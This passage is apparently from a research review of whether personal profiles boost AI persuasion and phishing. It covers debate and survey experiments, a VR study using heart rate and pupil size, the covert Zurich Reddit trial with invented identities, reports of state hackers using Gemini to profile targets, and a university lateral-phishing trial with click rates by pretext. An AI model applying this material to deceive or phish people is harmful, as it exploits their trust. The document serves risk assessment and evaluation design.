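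These experiments do show that a model can beat experts without having more personal data than they do. Unconstrained models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to +1.6). Removing the limits added 4.2 points, about ten times the average effect of personal data in the earlier experiments.

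The models' advantage over humans was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups that the researchers checked. Of 14 characteristics, only initial opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of the advantage. This suggests that a fact-heavy approach works on nearly everyone, which would leave little for tailoring to improve. It doesn't prove that tailoring adds little, because an approach can work on everyone without being the best one for each person.

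### Heart rate and pupil size as a profile

*Sensed but Not Told* studied persuasion using physiological data, which changes during a conversation and does not appear in what a person says. 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. Each participant had four conversations, and the model received these signals in two of them. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

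Before they knew, participants rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (interval 0.66 to 2.17). After they knew, the difference was 0.33 points (−0.11 to 0.78). Averaged over all conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the model's position with the signals than without (0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point toward it in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

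These effects are far larger than any from survey data in the bigger experiments, but there are two reasons to doubt that the signals caused them. The first is that the experiment had only 24 participants. With so few, the opinion estimate had to be about half a point or more to be statistically significant, so the experiment could detect a smaller effect only by overestimating it.

The other is that the model's instructions changed along with the data. Only when it had the signals was the model also told to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its argument. In a preliminary test, the researchers varied the signals and the instructions separately and asked four judges whether the replies adapted to emotion. The judges saw adaptation in 99.6% of cases with both, 15.1% with the instructions alone and 2.8% with the signals alone. This suggests that visible adaptation required both,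 but the test didn't measure whether the model read people's emotions correctly or persuaded them.

The adapting model also asked fewer questions. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the signals. Perhaps the model was more convincing because it was more assertive. The researchers could test this by keeping the instructions the same and feeding the model another person's signals. If it persuaded people equally well, the live measurements would be irrelevant.

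### The Reddit trial

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion, explain it and invite others to change their minds. They award a "delta" to any comment that does. In April 2025, the forum's moderators disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had spent several months posting AI-written comments there from accounts presented as those of ordinary users. Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counselor. The people who posted did not know they were in an experiment and had not consented. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments.

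The trial had three conditions. In the generic one, the model saw only the post. In the personalized one, another model also guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their earlier activity on Reddit. The third used a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. In a draft abstract, the researchers reported these success rates:

| Comments | Share that won a delta |
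|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users, for comparison | About 3% |

The rates for AI comments were three to six times the human rate, which drew attention. The personalization effect was one percentage point. The accounts posted roughly 1,700 comments, so even if all of them counted and the groups were equal in size, the confidence interval around that effect would extend more than four points either way. The trial therefore can't show whether personalization had a modest benefit or none.

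The model also had unusually detailed information in the generic condition, because the forum requires people to explain the reasoning behind their opinion and the model could read that explanation. The inferred attributes could only supplement it, and some were probably wrong, since even a good model misjudges some traits from people's posts.

Human users choose which posts to answer and rarely invent a personal history to suit the argument, so part of the gap between them and the AI may reflect the false identities rather than the quality of the arguments.

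After complaints from the moderators, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers said they would not publish the results. Outsiders can't check the rates without a published paper or data, so these rates deserve less weight than those from the other experiments.

### Why the debate result is larger

In the debates, personal data raised GPT-4's odds of persuasion by an estimated 49%. We can compare the other results with this by roughly converting them to odds ratios. Judging by the published standard errors, final opinions in the larger UK experiments had a standard deviation of about 16 points among people with the same initial opinion. An effect of 0.43 points is therefore about 0.027 standard deviations, or an odds ratio of about 1.05.

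| Experiment | Data the model got | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 debates | Six demographic and political facts | 1.49 (0.97 to 2.28) |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | 1.05 (1.03 to 1.08) |
| Timm and colleagues | Demographics and personality | 0.7 (0.25 to 1.9) |
| Reddit trial | Inferred attributes | 1.07 (0.8 to 1.45 at best) |

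**The model** probably doesn't explain the difference in results. The debates used GPT-4, but so did the written-message experiments that found no clear benefit from a profile. Newer models in the UK experiments also gained little from one.

Differences in baseline persuasiveness don't seem to explain the gap. If more persuasive models gained less from personal data, the weaker models in the UK experiments should have gained more from it. But in Study 1, the open models gained practically nothing, while GPT-4o gained 0.62 points in its second set of chats.

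The debate format is a more plausible explanation, since survey answers may be more useful when people are arguing for a side they were assigned. The public debate data can partly test this. If the explanation is right, the survey answers should have helped GPT-4 more against people arguing for a side they disagreed with.

GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences per stage in the debates. A persuader with so little space must pick one argument, and a profile could help it pick well, whereas a model that writes 300 words can make several arguments and let the reader respond to whichever one appeals. Hackenburg and colleagues have already built a version of their AI with human-length replies, so giving both versions a profile for half of the participants would test whether profiles help more when replies are short.

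Chance alone may explain the difference between the debates and the UK experiments. If the true odds ratio in the debates were 1.05, an estimate at least as far from it as 1.49 would occur about one time in nine. An estimate from an experiment of that size must also be around 1.5 to reach statistical significance, so the experiment could have detected an effect as small as the one in the UK experiments only by greatly exaggerating it.

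## Real attackers' data and whether the experiments overstate or understate risk

Researchers decide what data the model in an experiment has about its target. Attackers use whatever data they can find or steal, and some keep in touch with a target for weeks. Attackers' success rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in the experiments.

### Documented use of models to research targets

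Google's threat researchers have reported on hackers' use of AI every few months since January 2025. According to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, state-backed groups at first used models mainly to save time, for example by drafting phishing messages in several languages, and largely failed to gain new offensive capabilities. A year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported productivity gains in reconnaissance and social engineering.

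Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the North Korean group UNC2970 used Google's Gemini to profile high-value targets from public information. The group usually poses as corporate recruiters to reach defense companies. TechAfrica News (2026) reports that APT42, an Iranian group, used Gemini to research potential targets and to invent people to pose as.

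Connecting the research to an attack is harder. A Chinese group called TEMP.Hex used Gemini and other tools to compile details about specific people, including some in Pakistan. Google saw no direct targeting as a result, although the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to a campaign. FIR Risk's *E79* (2026), a commentary on Google's February report, covers a case with a closer link. A group called UNC6418 collected email addresses with Gemini and then targeted the same accounts. Even this case doesn't show that anyone fell for the messages, or that the group would have done worse with an ordinary search engine.

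Google's September 2026 report contains similar cases. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* mentions an Iranian group that used Gemini to find email addresses and write phishing messages in local languages, and North Korean groups that used AI to profile targets and create fake résumés. But Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

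Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that by November, Google had found a system that discovered and exploited software flaws without human involvement. But that system attacked websites, so it is little evidence that attackers have automated researching and persuading individual people.

### What the reports leave out

A model's developer can see what an attacker asks the model, but usually not whether the resulting email works. After a break-in, investigators can see that an email worked but may have no way to tell whether the attacker used a model to research the victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses both kinds of evidence, along with its own research, but matching the two for a particular victim takes some luck.

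Developers also see only the accounts they detect on their own services. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a Chinese group that ran a local model on cloud systems it had broken into. Google would have no record of what that model wrote. Czybik and colleagues assumed their attacker would use local models to avoid leaving such a record, so a campaign like their university trial might never appear in a developer's report.

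Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations have benefited. This is a sensible assumption for defenders, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is or whether any of it comes from personalization.

Statistics on successful attacks don't measure the effect of personalization either. Czybik and colleagues cite a report in which the security company Barracuda Networks found that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If ordinary phishing caused all the other breaches, a spear-phishing email would be nearly 2,000 times as likely as an ordinary one to lead to a breach, a far larger difference than the trials found. Spear phishers probably also choose more valuable targets, prepare for longer and do more with the access they gain, so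 the personal details may explain very little of the gap.

### Data that experiments rarely supply

Most experiments use public web pages or survey answers, but an attacker may also have private data. Help Net Security's *Iranian hackers use CHOSEN BRICK data-stealing malware to spy on dissidents* (2026) covers a joint warning from British, American and Dutch agencies about malware that steals contacts, emails and social media messages. It can also capture the victim's screen, which shows the attackers whom the victim knows and what they do each day. The agencies don't claim the attackers used AI.

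An attacker who could read a target's mailbox would see how the workplace communicates, which the profiles supplied by Francia and colleagues left out. The attacker would also find unfinished conversations and examples of how each coworker writes.

| Data about the target | Experiments | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages and posts | Often, through the model's own search | Available to anyone |
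| Job, coworkers and projects | Sometimes, from the target | Partly public, depending on the job |
| Age, politics and personality | Often, from a survey | Leaked or purchased records, or guesses |
| Name of the target's supervisor | Rarely | Sometimes on a public organization chart |
| Private emails, contacts and messages | Not in these experiments | After a break-in |

Attackers who have better data don't always use it. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, whose own trial appears below, cite a 2019 analysis of 113 million emails from 92 organizations. In that analysis, most attackers who had taken over an employee's account sent generic messages to the employee's colleagues, and many of those attacks still succeeded. Writing individual messages took time in 2019, but a model with access to the mailbox could remove that obstacle.

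Attackers may also spend much longer on each person than any experiment does. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a 2025 campaign against academics and critics of Russia by a group it calls UNC6293, which is probably backed by the Russian state. The attackers built rapport with their targets before persuading them to hand over a password that opened their mailboxes. In a case Citizen Lab (2025) documented, the first email invited the target to a consultation, a kind of invitation the target often received, and copied in what looked like four US State Department addresses. According to Security Affairs' *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*, the group typically pursues fewer than five people at a time. None of these accounts mentions AI, but they show that the most careful real attacks are very different from a single email sent to thousands of employees.

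### Phishing that appears to come from a colleague

One large trial did imitate an attacker with inside access. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 9,129 employees of an American university. Lateral phishing comes from inside the organization, usually from an account the attacker has taken over. The university's security team sent emails that appeared to come from internal addresses and bypassed its filters.

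GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails, and about 1,500 people got each one. The writers knew nothing about the individual recipients, and the instructions asked for generic text. The security team's software could then add details such as names. The context came from the apparent sender and the topic. These are the results for GPT-4's emails:

| Apparent sender and topic | Clicked | Entered data | Share of clickers who entered data |
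|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's supervisor, professional development | 21.3% | 11.1% | 52% |
| University address, glasses for a solar eclipse | 10.3% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Unknown colleague, remote job offer | 4.8% | 0.9% | 19% |

The supervisor email got 4.4 times as many clicks as the job offer (interval 3.5 to 5.6). The professional's versions differed by a similar factor, 4.8, so GPT-4's writing doesn't explain the gap. The ratio is also much larger than the 1.78 for personalized emails at TU Braunschweig. An attacker who knows who the recipient's boss is and can write from the boss's account may therefore get more clicks than one who has a page of facts about the recipient's research.

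However, the sender and the topic changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects. A job offer might do badly even from a supervisor. The trial didn't send the professional development email from an outside address, which would have measured the value of inside access.

The difference between the supervisor email and the job offer was even larger for data entry than for clicks. People were about 12 times as likely to enter data in response to the supervisor email as to the job offer (interval 7 to 20), so a trial that measured only clicks would have missed much of the difference.

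Bethany and colleagues also give separate figures for employees who supervise others. Combining both writers' emails gives these click rates:

| Email | Employees who supervise others | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| From a supervisor | 19.0% | 22.0% |
| Solar eclipse | 13.7% | 7.5% |
| Job offer | 0.7% | 5.3% |

The two groups responded very differently to the eclipse email and the job offer. But the supervisor email did best with both, so an attacker who could send it would gain nothing by choosing a different email for each group.

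GPT-4's eclipse email got significantly more clicks than the professional's (10.3% against 6.7%), while click rates for the other two topics were almost the same. Each writer produced only one email per topic, so the large trial measured click rates for those particular emails very precisely but didn't show how the two writers compare in general. The researchers also edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in personalization and urgency, which removed some of the ways a skilled human might have done better.

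Thirty-four of the 463 people who entered data answered a questionnaire. On average, they rated the internal address's influence on their trust at 4.77 out of 5, and urgency as a reason to respond at 3.43. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor that day, just before the phishing email arrived. A generic email sent to thousands of people will fit some of them by chance, which gives it part of the benefit of a profile without the attacker having to collect any data on them.

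### When a supplied profile gives an upper bound

Evaluators testing a model for dangerous capabilities can make the test cautious by doing all the reconnaissance themselves and giving the model an accurate profile of the target. If the model still fails to deceive or persuade, it should also fail when it has to find the facts itself. The result would then be an upper bound on what real attackers would achieve.

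The argument is appealing because supplied profiles are cheap and avoid searching for private individuals. It needs three premises:

- The supplied data is at least as good as an attacker's.
- The model uses the data competently.
- Nothing else about the test holds the result down.

The assumption that an experiment's data is at least as useful as a real attacker's seems safe when the attacker would have to guess the facts that participants gave in the survey. It fails if a web search would find something more useful than the survey answers, or if the attacker has a stolen mailbox.

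The models in some experiments may also have used the data poorly. Those at TU Braunschweig may have handled long profiles badly, and GPT-4 seems to have misused its profiles on two of the four issues that Hackenburg and Margetts tested. Such failures limit what a particular model achieves with particular instructions, but an attacker who uses a better model, or gives the model fewer facts, might have more success with the same person.

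The third premise fails if participants expect phishing or can't reply, or if the model can write only a sentence or two. Even with perfect profiles, a test that allows one short email provides little evidence about an attacker who exchanges messages for three weeks.

Personal data also "fail" only if the results rule out a worrying effect; a statistically insignificant result isn't enough. The GPT-4 debates hardly limit how large the benefit of personal data could be, because the interval for that benefit is so wide. The much larger experiments in the United Kingdom limit the average benefit to about 0.6 points, but only for the data and models they tested in short chats, not for other data or longer relationships.

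A model's success with a supplied profile does not show that a real attacker would succeed, because the attacker may be unable to obtain that profile.

### Conditions that push results up or down

The same condition can affect the success rate and the personalization effect differently. This table gives the likely direction of the error compared with a real attack:

| Condition in the experiment | Success rate | Personalization effect |
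|---|---|---|
| Participants supply accurate data | Too high | Usually too high |
| Participants expect a phishing test | Too low | Unclear |
| Emails bypass the spam filter | Too high | Possibly too low |
| Small local models write the emails | Too low | Unclear |
| The model gets one short contact | Too low | Unclear |
| Researchers count clicks as successes | Too high | Possibly too low |

**Accurate data** makes personalized messages look better than they would in an attack, where some profiles are wrong and others are empty.

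**Warnings** reduce clicks, but they may reduce clicks on generic emails more than on personalized ones, especially if earlier training used similar generic emails. A warning about targeted marketing emails, like the one Heiding and colleagues gave, could instead make personalized emails more believable.

At the university studied by Bethany and colleagues, spam filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed 934 known attacks, about 5% of the total. Hundreds of copies of one email are usually easier to recognize than hundreds of different emails, so experiments that bypass the filter probably help generic emails more than personalized ones.

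Weak models probably write worse emails with or without a profile, so the personalization effect could be larger or smaller with a better model.

Short contact in the experiments leaves the model no time to build trust or learn about the target through conversation. The initial profile could therefore be more valuable in the experiment than in a long exchange. But a real attacker may need that profile to get a first reply.

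A click doesn't always lead to a loss. Across all six emails in the lateral phishing trial, 44% of the people who clicked entered data. Heiding and colleagues put the chance that a click makes money for the attacker at only 2.35%, a median taken from marketing, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a stolen password may not lead to any money. Losses also depend on who falls for an attack. An earlier real attack at the same university affected only seven accounts, but it targeted senior people and cost an estimated $73,500.

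### Is the university result a lower bound?

Czybik and colleagues describe their click rates as a lower bound on what real attackers would achieve. They used small local models, read only five web pages per person and had to warn the staff. They cite an earlier field experiment in which people who got no warning clicked more often.

Each of these points is reasonable if everything else stays the same. A better model or an attacker who gave no warning would probably have got more clicks from the same inboxes. But the university let every email past its spam filter, which tends to make the experiment overstate the risk. The net effect depends on how many emails a real attacker could deliver.

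Even if better models matched the human expert's click rate of 24.2%, filters that stopped more than about 57% of the emails would bring the click rate per email sent below the trial's 10.4%. If only 5% of the emails got through, the rate would be 1.2%.

Czybik and colleagues have some evidence that filters would not have mattered much. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails they tested. This supports their claim for that filter and those emails, but the claim may not hold once a campaign has been running for a while because, as they note, the repeated sender names would have been a reliable signal for blocking it.

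Their claim about personalization is weaker. They conclude that in other places, where people have had less training and no warning, the impact of personalization would be "even greater". Yet they also suggest that training had made their staff better at recognizing generic phishing. If so, untrained people would click on more generic emails, and the advantage of personalized ones might shrink. With invented numbers:

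| | Generic | Personalized | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and warned | 6% | 10% | 4 points | 1.7 |
| Untrained | 12% | 15% | 3 points | 1.25 |

In this example, both click rates are higher without training, so the trial's rates are a lower bound. But the personalization effect is smaller without training, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether real workplaces resemble the example. Its click rates are plausibly a lower bound for emails that reach an inbox, but there is no similar reason to treat its personalization effect as a lower bound.

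### A trial that would settle the question

A better trial would randomly divide the employees of a large organization into three groups. The same model would write to everyone, using the same set of senders and topics. It would have no profile for one group, a profile it gathered itself for another, and a verified supplied profile for the third. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

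| Profile | Click rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Self-gathered | 9% |
| Verified and supplied | 11% |

Perfect reconnaissance would then add five percentage points. The model's own research would add three, and its errors and gaps would account for the difference. If the self-gathered profiles did better than the supplied ones, the supplied profiles would not be an upper bound for that model and data. Researchers could find out why by adding a fourth group that uses the self-gathered profiles with the mistakes corrected. This would distinguish the harm done by wrong facts from the benefit of facts missing from the supplied profiles.

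The details of the design matter:

- Researchers should assign people to groups before the search and keep everyone in their group, including people for whom the model finds nothing. Otherwise, they would again be comparing employees with a public record to employees without one.
- The verified profiles should come from the employer's records. Asking staff to fill in a form shortly beforehand would alert them. The security team could hold the profiles and give the researchers only anonymous totals, as happened in the lateral phishing trial.
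- The trial should record data entry and reports to the security team as well as clicks, without storing any passwords.

The main difficulty is sample size. With the invented click rates, an experiment would need about 1,200 people per group to detect the gain of three percentage points from the model's own research, and about 3,500 per group to detect the loss of two points from its mistakes. The second test would need more than 10,000 people in total, which is more than either university employed.

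Researchers could also vary the sender within each group, so that half of the emails appear to come from a colleague and half from outside. That would show whether a profile still helps an attacker who already controls an internal account. Varying the warning in the same way would test the claim about untrained staff. But each of these additions tests whether one factor changes the effect of another, and detecting a change as large as the original effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the effect itself.
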